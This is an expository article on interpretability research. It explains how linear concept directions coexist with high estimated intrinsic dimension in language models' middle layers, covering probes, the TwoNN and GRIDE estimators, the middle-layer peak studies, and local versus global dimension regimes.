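# How linear concept directions coexist with high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers of language models

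## Concept directions, intrinsic dimension and the apparent conflict between them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. Researchers study these lists because they hold what the model has extracted from the text so far. Two results about them, both most visible towards the middle of the stack, seem to conflict. A single direction in the space of the lists often shows whether a text is favourable or hostile in tone. Yet in roughly the same layers, the lists appear to vary in more independent ways than in the layers before and after.

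### Activations, probes and directions

The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is an activation. If it has 4,096 entries, it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, build this point by addition. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out normalisation:

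h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h′_ℓ is the sum after the attention module has added its output, and the running total h is called the residual stream. No operation in the stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is no reason to expect a concept to align with one of them, and it may lie along any direction. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can hold information about the whole text. Most studies of whole sentences therefore use that activation.

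Researchers usually test whether a layer holds a concept by training a linear probe. For example, a researcher might take a thousand film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, run each through the language model, and save the activation h at layer 15. The researcher then fits a vector of weights w and a constant b, leaving the language model unchanged, so that w·h + b is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. If the probe also classifies new reviews correctly, sentiment is linearly readable at layer 15. A concept direction is a vector φ for which the projection φ·h indicates whether, or how strongly, the concept is present. The probe's w is one candidate for φ.

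The linear representation hypothesis generalizes from such cases. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier essay by Smith in distinguishing a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents. In the strong form, every feature the model uses has its own direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with weights that depend on the input. In the weak form, only some features have directions.

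The strong form is almost certainly false. For instance, the days of the week lie on a circle in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts, then asking whether a linear map predicts the feature within a stated error. This narrower claim is the useful one here because the puzzle concerns a particular concept at a particular layer. It doesn't address whether the model uses the direction to produce its output, which takes a different kind of experiment to show.

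### Four quantities called dimension

Much of the confusion comes from the word "dimension". For example, a helix, the curve of a coiled spring, with radius 1, height 10 and ten turns can represent time, with each point standing for a moment and each turn for one week. The height of a point gives the time elapsed, and its position around the turn gives the day of the week. This curve can be placed in a space of 4,096 coordinates.

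| Quantity | What it counts | Value for the helix |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension (D) | Coordinates of an activation | 4,096 |
| Linear dimension | Principal components needed to hold a stated share of the variance, usually 99% | 3 |
| Intrinsic dimension (ID) | Independent ways in which points can vary near one another, even if the set is curved | 1 |
| Dimension of a concept subspace | Dimensions of the smallest linear subspace that carries one concept | 1 for elapsed time, 2 for the day of the week |

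Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the points' variance each accounts for. The linear dimension is the number of components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, so it depends on the cut-off. In this helix, height alone accounts for about 89% of the variance, so a cut-off of 80% gives a linear dimension of 1, while a cut-off of 99% gives 3. The choice of cut-off matters when comparing results across fields. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) mentions 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience and calls the linear quantity "embedding dimension". It also uses a ring to show the difference between linear and intrinsic dimension. A flat ring needs two linear dimensions and a warped one needs three or more, but a single angle locates every point on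 either.

The last row of the table needs some care too, because a good probe for a yes-or-no question does not prove that the variable behind the question is one-dimensional. Elapsed time has a concept direction, the vertical axis, but the day of the week does not, because it takes two coordinates to locate a point on a circle. A probe for "is it Tuesday?" would still succeed. All the Tuesdays sit on the same arc of the circle, and the projection onto the direction from the circle's centre to the middle of that arc exceeds a suitable threshold only there.

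Language models contain curves of this kind. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted a generalized helix to the activations of the numbers 0 to 99 in three models. The helix combines four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a component that grows in proportion to the number. A single variable, the number, thus occupies a subspace of up to nine dimensions, one of which gives the number's size.

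Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar in how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the average activations for the counts 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The curve looks like a helix in its first three principal components, and it takes six to capture 95% of the variance. They explain the curve as a trade-off, since one dimension would not keep the counts distinct enough and 150 perpendicular dimensions would be wasteful. Both groups mapped their curves in early layers, so the curves don't establish what happens in the middle layers. The curves do show that in a real model, a concept can be readable along a single direction and have an intrinsic dimension of one while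 its subspace has several dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension is easier to picture for whole texts. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) generated sentences from a fixed template with twelve open slots and fifty possible words for each. If the slots vary freely, the sentences have twelve degrees of freedom, however many coordinates the model uses to represent them. If the words come in fixed pairs, the sentences have six. Researchers hope to recover a count like this from the activations alone, and the team found that estimates of intrinsic dimension reflect how freely the parts of the sentences combine.

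### The two findings

In the middle layers of a language model, many concepts can be read along a direction, often more clearly than in the final layer. The survey by Lee and colleagues collects such results for concepts including sentiment, political perspective and truthfulness.

The estimated intrinsic dimension also peaks around there. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured it in five models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. In all five, it rises to a distinct peak and then falls. The estimates are on the order of ten, so even a "high-dimensional" layer has only tens of intrinsic dimensions out of the 4,096 available.

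Cheng and colleagues found both linear concept directions and high intrinsic dimension in the same models. They trained linear classifiers on every layer to recognise the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments, and the accuracy of both levelled off within the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks. Their probes for grammar and meaning also did well at the peak, but these were small MLPs, so they do not establish that this information lies along directions. The dimension estimates also came from general text (books, Wikipedia and a mixed web corpus), while the classifiers were trained on reviews and comments, so the high dimension and the readable sentiment were found in different sets of points from the same layer.

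The peak intrinsic dimension of 40 is also an estimate. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue on theoretical and empirical grounds that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a network's representations. If they are right, the peak could still reflect a real change in how activations are arranged relative to their neighbours, but it would be risky to conclude that the activations have 40 degrees of freedom.

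### Why the findings seem to conflict

Abstraction usually means leaving out details. Recognising that two reviews are both favourable, for example, involves ignoring that one is about a western and the other about a cartoon. A representation that ignores more should, it seems, have fewer ways to vary, and a good deal of research on neural networks supports this intuition. Cheng and colleagues start from the view that compression underlies representations that generalise. They cite work, mostly on artificial and biological vision, that links low intrinsic dimension to robustness against noise and to classes that are easier to separate with a linear boundary. On that view, the layer where sentiment becomes readable should have low intrinsic dimension.

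An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues seemed to confirm this for transformers, finding that semantic information forms while the dimension is falling. Cheng and colleagues place it at the peak instead. They suspect that part of the disagreement comes from method, since Valeriani's team averaged the activations of all tokens and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The models also seem to discard surface information even as the dimension rises, which makes the conflict harder to explain. In Cheng's experiments, probes for a sentence's length and the particular words in it become less accurate in the layers approaching the peak.

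### Why there is no contradiction

The conflict depends on sliding from "one direction reads the concept" to "the activations have few dimensions". Imagine forty independent random numbers z₁, …, z₄₀, each from a normal distribution with the same variance, and place them in the 4,096-dimensional space along forty perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q₄₀:

h = z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + … + z₄₀q₄₀

The result is a Gaussian cloud with intrinsic dimension 40. Yet the projection q₁·h returns z₁ exactly, because the other thirty-nine terms are perpendicular to q₁ and contribute nothing. If z₁ is sentiment, a linear probe recovers sentiment perfectly. Holding sentiment constant lowers the intrinsic dimension only to 39, because everything else about the text can still vary.

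A variable can be read without error along a single direction both on the helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and in this cloud, which has an intrinsic dimension of 40. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a layer's intrinsic dimension from finding a concept direction in it. A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that a concept has a direction. The helix has only one degree of freedom, yet the day of the week can't be read from it along any single direction.

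A layer that makes many independent graded concepts linearly readable at once must have a high intrinsic dimension. If fifteen graded concepts can vary independently and each has its own direction, the projections onto those directions fill a fifteen-dimensional region. A linear map cannot add degrees of freedom, so the activations must have an intrinsic dimension of at least fifteen. Yes-or-no concepts don't raise this minimum, because they split the activations into groups without adding a new way to vary near any point. Jazayeri and Ostojic report a related idea about linear dimension in the brain, that more dimensions make it easier to extract several variables without interference, although too many can harm generalisation.

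### What still needs explaining

The Gaussian cloud shows that the two findings can coexist, but it does not describe a real middle layer, because its linear and intrinsic dimensions are both 40. In the language models that Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues measured, the average over the layers was on the order of ten for the intrinsic dimension and a thousand for the linear dimension. The linear dimension also grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. A flat cloud could produce such a gap only if the estimator badly understated its intrinsic dimension. Otherwise, the activations must curve, fall into separate pieces, or both. It is still an open question which arrangement produces the gap while keeping sentiment readable along one direction.

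The Gaussian example does not explain why abstract content becomes readable at the layers where the estimated dimension peaks rather than at others. The existing proofs that training favours linear structure apply only to the last layer, and the survey by Lee and colleagues lists the stronger linearity of intermediate layers as an open problem. Cheng's evidence is that the readability and the peak occur at the same layers, and her team calls for experiments that constrain the dimension directly to test for a causal link.

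There are three possible explanations for how linear concept directions coexist with high intrinsic dimension. The first is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has coordinates by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each feature can then stay readable while the many combinations of active features spread the activations over many dimensions. The second is a union of subspaces, in which the activations for each task stay within their own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces together cover far more dimensions than any one of them. The third is that the readable direction and the high dimension may belong to different scales of the same set of activations. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) shows that an estimate of intrinsic dimension can describe either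 the variation within one word's group of activations or the variation between words, depending on how many neighbours the estimate uses.

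## Measuring the dimension of a middle layer

Each of these explanations has to account for the dimensions that researchers measure. To measure them, researchers choose a set of texts and save the last token's activation for each text at every layer. They then estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension at several neighbourhood scales and look for a range of scales over which the estimate stays roughly constant. Finally, they compute the linear dimension of the same activations.

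### Choosing the texts

Cheng and colleagues' set-up is a good template. They drew 50,000 different 20-token sequences from each of three corpora: BookCorpus (novels), WikiText (text from Wikipedia) and the Pile (a mixture of web pages, code, research papers and other text). A sequence could stop mid-sentence. They split each set into five batches of 10,000 and repeated every estimate on each batch, which shows how much the result depends on the sample. At a given layer, each batch is a cloud of 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

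The estimated dimension of a layer depends on the texts used to measure it. In all five of Cheng's models, the novels gave lower estimates than the other two corpora, perhaps because lower-cased fiction is the least like the models' training text. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, gave six models several sets of sentences and found that the maximum dimension largely followed sentence length. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences and lowest for sentences of 8 to 13 words. One set had only 2,176 sentences per batch, compared with 10,000 for the others, and they suspect that the smaller sample lowered its estimates. The sentences in that set also ended in various parts of speech, which may have affected how the dimension varied across layers.

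A comparison between two sets of texts is therefore most reliable when both sets have the same number of texts, the texts are the same length, and their final words are similar in kind and variety. Someone who has found a sentiment direction in film reviews should measure the dimension on those reviews as well as on general text, so that both results describe the same set of points.

### TwoNN: dimension from two distances

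The most common estimator for language models is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco and colleagues published in 2017. For each point, it uses only the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. A ball in many dimensions has nearly all its volume close to its surface, so if points fill the ball evenly, a point's first two neighbours are almost equally far away. On a line, the second neighbour is often several times as far away as the first.

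To turn this into a formula, suppose that the points have constant density in d dimensions around a given point, at least as far as its second neighbour. Take r₂ as known. Exactly one other point, the nearest neighbour, lies inside the ball of radius r₂, and because the density is constant, it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/μ of the centre, for some number μ greater than 1, is therefore (1/μ)^d. But r₁ is at most r₂/μ exactly when the ratio r₂/r₁ is at least μ, so

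P(r₂/r₁ ≥ μ) = μ^(−d)

This is a Pareto distribution, and its density is d·μ^(−d−1). With N points whose ratios are μ₁, …, μ_N, and treating the ratios as independent, the log-likelihood of d is N ln d − (d + 1)(ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N). Its derivative is zero at

d̂ = N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N)

Neither the density nor the ambient dimension appears in the result, so the density can vary across the cloud as long as it changes little within each small neighbourhood.

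For example, suppose five activations have the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.03, 1.10 and 1.01. Their natural logarithms are about 0.020, 0.049, 0.030, 0.095 and 0.010, which add up to 0.203. Dividing five by 0.203 gives an estimated dimension of about 25. Without the point whose ratio is 1.10, the estimate would be about 37, so five points are far too few. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by √N, or about 1% of the estimate for a batch of 10,000. At that size, sampling error matters much less than whether the assumptions hold.

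TwoNN assumes that the density of points is constant out to each point's second neighbour. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* and found that, in their data, the density stayed constant on average out to the sixth neighbour.

Noise is harder to deal with. Suppose points on a curved two-dimensional sheet are each displaced by a tiny random amount in every direction. If the sample is so dense that nearest neighbours are closer together than the noise is wide, TwoNN measures the noise and greatly overestimates the sheet's dimension. Valeriani and colleagues used Facco's remedy of discarding points at random, keeping a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Neighbours in the thinned sample are farther apart, so the noise matters less. The team looked for sample sizes at which the estimate hardly changed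 and reported the values for a quarter of the data.

### GRIDE and the search for a plateau

Throwing away data makes an estimate less stable. GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator of Denti and colleagues (2022), keeps every point and uses more distant neighbours, replacing the first and second with the k-th and 2k-th, where k is the neighbourhood scale. In d dimensions, a ball's radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d) for the ball to hold twice as many points, so d is roughly ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two neighbours' distances. If the 64th neighbour is typically 1.75% farther away than the 32nd, the dimension is about 40.

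GRIDE itself uses the exact distribution of the ratio μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ under locally constant density, which is

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

B is the beta function, which only makes the total probability equal 1. When k = 1, the formula reduces to the TwoNN density. For larger k, a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely.

Cheng and colleagues ran GRIDE with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plotted the estimate against k for several layers, and picked a value of k by eye from the plateau, where the curves are flat. At smaller scales, noise inflates the estimate, and at larger ones, the curvature of the set and changes in density distort it. For ordinary text, they chose values between 16 and 128, most often 32, using the same value for every layer of a given model and corpus. Halving or doubling k barely changed the estimates and preserved the shape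 of the profile.

This is reassuring about the choice of k, but a larger k requires the density to be roughly constant over more neighbours. With k = 32 it has to be roughly constant out to the 64th neighbour, and Valeriani's check on other data supported this only out to about the sixth. We also can't tell from a plateau whether the estimate reflects variation within groups or between them, a distinction that Osman and colleagues draw.

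The last step, computing the linear dimension, is easier, but it requires a sample much larger than the ambient dimension, because N points span at most N − 1 dimensions. With 2,000 activations, for example, the measured linear dimension cannot exceed 1,999.

### Where the peak appears

Cheng and colleagues applied GRIDE to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, five open models with 32 layers each. In four of them, the phase of high dimension starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. These borders are partly conventional because the team marked the end of a peak at the nearest inflection point after the maximum. The phase can begin a fifth of the way through the model, so "middle layers" is a loose description. A second peak comes near the final layer and is smaller than the first, except in OLMo, where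 it is as high.

Two comparisons suggest that the peak depends on whether the text makes sense and on what the model has learned, and is not a by-product of the architecture. In the first, the team shuffled the tokens of each corpus before cutting it into sequences, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning. The estimated dimension then stayed low in every layer. In the second, they followed Pythia through training, using its published checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model). The untrained network showed no peak. As training went on, the dimension rose and the profile became more sharply peaked, up to the final checkpoint at step 143,000.

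The height of the peak also increases with model size across the Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, mostly between the first two. The width doubles from 2,560 coordinates in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest, but the peak dimension does not double.

### What changes at the peak

Cheng and colleagues tested whether high-dimensional layers hold different information from the others by comparing which texts are neighbours in different layers. They found each text's nearest neighbour in layer A and ranked that neighbour by its distance from the text in layer B. With N texts and an average rank of R, the information imbalance from A to B is 2R/N. It is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also nearest neighbours in B, and close to 1 if distances in A don't predict distances in B. With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1. Baroni and colleagues cite simulations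 in which a value of 0.1 corresponds to two representations sharing 90% of their features.

In this comparison, texts that are neighbours at the peak are often far apart in the first layer, so the model has largely rearranged its input by the peak. Peak layers also predict fewer of the layers after them than other layers do. The peak layers of different models predict one another well, with an imbalance below 0.1. Those of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predict the peak layers of other models better than they are predicted by them, while Pythia's and OPT's peak layers predict each other well.

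The agreement between models makes it less likely that the peak is an accident of one training run. But some pairs of layers outside the peaks match equally well, so high dimension isn't necessary for agreement.

The link with model quality is weaker. Surprisal is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token, so better models have lower surprisal. Across combinations of model and corpus, the height of the peak has a rank correlation of −0.46 with surprisal, which is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.09). The layer at which the peak begins has a correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01), so better models tend to reach high dimension in earlier layers. But both correlations use fifteen points from only five models. Points from the same model are hardly independent, so even the second p-value is probably too small.

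The evidence that abstract content appears at the peak comes from probes. Only the sentiment and toxicity probes were linear, so only they bear directly on concept directions. Cheng and colleagues tested these on texts held out from training, which reduces the risk that they separated the classes by chance. The probes for syntax and meaning were MLPs with one hidden layer of 200 units, and they had to detect swapped words, clauses in the wrong order and words that don't fit. They performed at chance when the team shuffled the labels, so they were not simply memorising examples.

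### Linear and intrinsic dimension come apart

Lee and colleagues compared the linear and intrinsic dimensions of the same activations, using a 99% cut-off for the linear dimension and TwoNN for the intrinsic dimension. They tested seven Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, as well as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They used text from the Pile and their own template sentences, in which the words were either chosen independently or tied together in groups of two, three or four.

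| Change or comparison | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 more coordinates in the model (Pythia, text from the Pile) | Rises by about 2 | Rises by about 810 |
| Shuffling the words of each sentence | Falls | Rises |
| Tying the words in larger groups | Falls | Falls |
| Rank correlation with the compressed size of the dataset | Between −0.36 and 0.05 | 0.86 or more in seven of nine models |

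The team calculated the first row by fitting straight lines to the averages over all layers. The linear dimension grows more slowly for the template sentences, by about 360 to 460 for every 1,000 coordinates, but the contrast is the same.

Shuffling the text separates the two quantities most clearly, because it moves them in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowers intrinsic dimension, but they chose the scale k separately for normal and shuffled text (for Llama on novels, 32 for one and 128 for the other), so the change of scale might have caused the fall. Lee's team ruled this out by finding the same fall with TwoNN, which always uses the first two neighbours.

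They conclude that the linear dimension tracks the surface form of text and the intrinsic dimension tracks its meaning. The last row of the table supports the claim about linear dimension. They measured each dataset's surface complexity by its size after compression with gzip, a standard file-compression program that does not take meaning into account. Shuffled text compresses less well and has a higher linear dimension. Two small Pythia models are exceptions, and one of them has a correlation of −0.50.

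The second half is more open to doubt. Shuffled sentences are meaningless, but they are also unlike anything in the training data, and either fact could lower the intrinsic dimension. Pythia's training history fits the explanation based on meaning better. Shuffling first lowers the dimension at about step 1,000, when scores on language and reasoning benchmarks also begin to rise. Before that point, the dimension varies with word combinations in both shuffled and ordinary sentences.

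Their template sentences can be used to check the estimates because the number of free choices is known. That number falls by nine, from twelve to three, when the team ties the words together in groups of four, but the estimated dimensions differ by around 25 by the end of training. So TwoNN puts the datasets in the right order, but its values are not counts of the free choices. The same caution applies to the estimate of 40 for a middle layer, especially because the estimates rise from layer to layer, which the true dimension provably cannot do.

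A linear dimension in the thousands doesn't mean thousands of equally important directions. Lee's team also tried the participation ratio, which equals n when n principal components share the variance equally and is lower when a few dominate. They rejected it as a measure of linear dimension because it came out below the TwoNN estimate, and a set cannot vary in more independent ways than the flat space containing it. The number of components it indicated held 60% to 80% of the variance, so at most a few tens of directions account for most of the variation, and the rest form a very long tail of weak ones. A concept direction could lie in either group. If sentiment lies in the tail, a probe can still read it, although sentiment then has little influence on which activations are neighbours.

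### Meaning at the peak or in the valley after it

Valeriani and colleagues located the semantic content in a different part of the network. They worked mainly with two families of transformers: ESM-2, trained on protein sequences, and iGPT, trained to predict the pixels of images. In ESM-2, the intrinsic dimension peaks at 20 to 32, depending on model size, in the first third of the network. It then drops to between 5 and 7 and stays there for more than half of the layers. In the larger iGPT models, it peaks at 28 or 32, falls to 22 at about 40% of the depth, and then rises again.

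To find which layers capture meaning, they counted how many of a point's nearest neighbours share its label. In the low-dimensional layers of ESM-2, about 80% of a protein's neighbours belong to the same superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor, even when close relatives are excluded. In the largest iGPT model, 35% of an image's neighbours show the same kind of object at the layer where the dimension is lowest, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance among 300 kinds. In both model families, the share keeps growing as the dimension falls, which is strong evidence that the low-dimensional layers of these models capture meaning.

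The test on language was only preliminary. It used Llama-2-70B and a standard set of sentences labelled for sentiment. Across the layers, the intrinsic dimension had three peaks separated by two valleys. Nearest neighbours most often had the same sentiment label in the first valley, about 30% of the way through the layers.

Cheng and colleagues reply by pointing to two differences in method, one of which is averaging over tokens. Averaging probably isn't the full explanation. When Valeriani's team tested its effect in an image-recognition network, it lowered the dimension but kept the shape of the profile, although that network was not a transformer and did not process text.

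The choice of probe could explain more. In the forty-dimensional Gaussian cloud of the previous section, a linear probe classifies sentiment without error, but the distance between two points depends equally on all forty directions. In a sample of 10,000 points, a point and its nearest neighbour fall on the same side of the sentiment direction only about two times in three. With ten directions instead of forty, they would do so about five times in six, while the linear probe's accuracy would not change. A test based on neighbours therefore gives higher scores to layers of low dimension, even when a linear probe can read the concept equally well in all of them.

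This makes the two results compatible. A concept direction could become readable at the peak, and the neighbours could start sharing the concept later, as other variation shrinks. The valley and the high-dimensional phase also occur at similar depths, with the valley in Llama-2-70B at 30% of the depth and the phase in most of Cheng's models running from about 20% to 60%. A direct test would run a linear probe and a neighbour-based probe on the same layers of one language model, with the same texts and the same way of choosing tokens. Neither study did this. Until someone does, Cheng's linear classifiers are the better guide to where a sentiment direction appears because, unlike the neighbour count, they test for a direction.

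### Replications

Baroni and colleagues later found the middle peak in more models. They applied TwoNN to six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Three of the models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-14B and a newer OLMo, were not in Cheng's study. All six have a peak in the middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen have another in the late layers. The probes for syntax and meaning again tend to reach their best accuracy within the peak, but the curves are noisier than in the original study. Cheng and Baroni co-wrote both papers, so the later one is more a replication with new models and texts than an independent check.

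Smaller models also show the peak. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a maximum TwoNN estimate of 19 to 22 for six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, or 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension. The maximum hardly changes while the width more than doubles. This agrees with Lee's result for averages over layers but is harder to reconcile with the growth that Cheng and colleagues saw between the Pythia models, so the height of the peak may depend on the model family and the texts.

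The shape doesn't seem to depend on the choice of estimator. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes a "hunchback-like shape" that peaks in the middle layers with TwoNN, GRIDE and MLE (an older maximum-likelihood method). But all three use distances between neighbours and assume an even density around each point, so they could share the same error.

The most useful new evidence comes from Baroni and colleagues, who compared sentences with almost the same words but different structures. They extended sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" to four clauses, and compared them with versions in which "that" replaces each "and", nesting each clause inside the one before. The nested versions have a higher intrinsic dimension in all six models, and in five of them the two curves of dimension across layers separate at the generic peak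 or just before it. With only two clauses, the difference is slight or absent. Since the vocabulary is almost the same, the extra dimension must come from how the model processes sentence structure. This supports the view that the peak layers combine words into larger meanings, but other contrasts show different patterns. Sentences with a clause embedded in the middle have a higher dimension mainly before the peak, and ambiguous sentences have a slightly higher one almost throughout.

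### Testing for a causal link

None of these studies tests whether changing the dimension affects abstraction. Baroni and colleagues came closest. They removed one layer at a time, passing the residual stream straight to the next layer, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. For the four-clause sentences, four of the six models changed their predictions especially often when the removed layer was within the peak. In Qwen the most sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma the effect was stronger for the simpler sentences. For the other types of sentence, the models showed no such sensitivity in the middle layers. The team calls this a proof of concept for a causal link. But removing a layer removes everything it contributes, so the experiment shows that these layers matter for nested sentences without showing whether their high dimension matters.

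Researchers have long known from brain recordings that the middle layers of language models are the best at predicting activity in a person's language areas. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that layers with higher intrinsic dimension match the brain better, which we would expect if both the brain and those layers build abstract meanings. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), however, activations from image captions best predicted brain activity in high-level vision in layers after the high-dimension phase. Both findings are correlations across layers, and many things change from one layer to the next.

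Fine-tuning a model on brain data can provide stronger evidence than a correlation across layers, because it intervenes on the model. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) belongs to this line of work, and its title states the causal claim. The test is to train a model to predict brain responses better, then see whether its intrinsic dimension and the meaning in its activations increase too. The evidence would be stronger still if equally long training on something unrelated to the brain had no such effect. Even then, an increase in both wouldn't show that one causes the other, since fine-tuning can alter many properties of a model at once and might raise both separately. To isolate the effect of dimension, an experimenter would have to limit it in the peak layers while training the model on the same text, then check whether a linear probe could still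 recover sentiment there.

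## Telling local dimension from global dimension

An estimate of the intrinsic dimension of a set of activations depends on how far away the neighbours used by the estimator are. For example, suppose 500 short line segments are scattered through a twenty-dimensional ball, with twenty points on each segment. An estimator that compares the distances to a point's fifth and tenth nearest neighbours uses only points on the same segment, and gives a local dimension of about 1. An estimator that compares the distances to the 50th and 100th uses points on other segments, and gives a global dimension many times higher because it reflects how the segments fill the ball.

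*Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) uses the term "ε-scale intrinsic dimension" for the dimension that data appear to have at a distance ε. Mathematicians usually use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the limit of this value as ε shrinks to zero. Much of the disagreement about the middle-layer peak comes from the difference between these two quantities.

Gupta, Nagarsekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *eDCF* that, in noisy data, the estimate tends to fall as the distance grows and then settle at a lower value. In language models, using more distant neighbours can raise the estimate instead.

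### The local and global regimes

Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 Wikipedia texts each, varying the number of distinct nouns that the texts end with. Each text has three full sentences and part of a fourth, which stops at a chosen noun. The number of nouns ranges from one, shared by all the texts, to 10,000, one for each text. The nine datasets in between range from 25 nouns with 400 texts each to 5,000 nouns with two texts each. The team ran GRIDE on the last token's activation at every layer of eight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia.

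At every scale, the estimates were low throughout the network for datasets with few nouns and high for those with many. The exception was one dataset, not the same one at every scale, whose estimates were low in the early layers and high by the last layers.

A model's activations for the same word in different contexts lie closer together than its activations for different words, so each noun has its own cloud of points. Let N be the number of texts, n the number of different nouns and m = N/n the number of texts per noun. If the clouds are well separated, a point's nearest m − 1 neighbours share its noun and all the others have a different one.

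GRIDE compares two neighbours of each point. Osman's team uses k for the farther one, so the nearer one is number k/2, and their k = 64 corresponds to Cheng's k = 32. In their notation, there are three cases:

- If k < m, both neighbours share the point's noun. The estimate describes how one word's activation varies with its context, which is the local regime.
- If k ≥ m but k/2 < m, only the nearer neighbour shares the noun, and the estimate mixes the two kinds of variation.
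- If k/2 ≥ m, both neighbours have other nouns. The estimate describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime.

The switch begins when m = k. Since m = N/n, this happens at n = N/k different nouns, and it is complete at n = 2N/k. The table applies this rule to the six scales the team used, with N = 10,000.

| Scale (k) | Nouns at which the switch begins (N/k) | Nouns at which it is complete (2N/k) | Dataset that falls in between |
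|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,000 nouns |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 nouns |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 nouns |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 nouns |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 nouns |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 nouns |

The rule has no fitted constants and implies that the switch depends only on the ratio k/m. When the team plotted the estimates against this ratio, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided, with some extra noise in the last layer. The switch came at the predicted point in all eight models. It also did when the team used MLE instead of GRIDE, and when the texts ended in a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names.

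To check that the clouds are separate, the team measured what share of each point's m − 1 nearest neighbours had the same noun. The share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers in every dataset. It fell in the later layers, reaching 0.2 to 0.4 at the end for the datasets with the most nouns, which is still far above the roughly 1/n expected by chance. The rule is therefore well supported in the middle layers, where dimension peaks.

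### How the regimes can mislead

Overlooking the switch from local to global dimension can reverse the result of a comparison. With 10,000 texts and k = 128, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the texts contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With these settings, the switch begins at 78 words and is complete at 156, so the estimate for nouns measured differences between words, while the one for prepositions mostly measured differences between contexts. When both groups were limited to 25 words with 400 texts each and matched for word frequency, both estimates were local and prepositions had the higher dimension.

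Estimates for ordinary text are likely to mix the local and global regimes. About one in twenty words in English prose is "the", so about 500 of 10,000 random sequences might end in it. At k = 64, the points for those sequences would be in the local regime, while the points for a word that ends only three sequences would be in the global regime. A single estimate for the layer averages over both.

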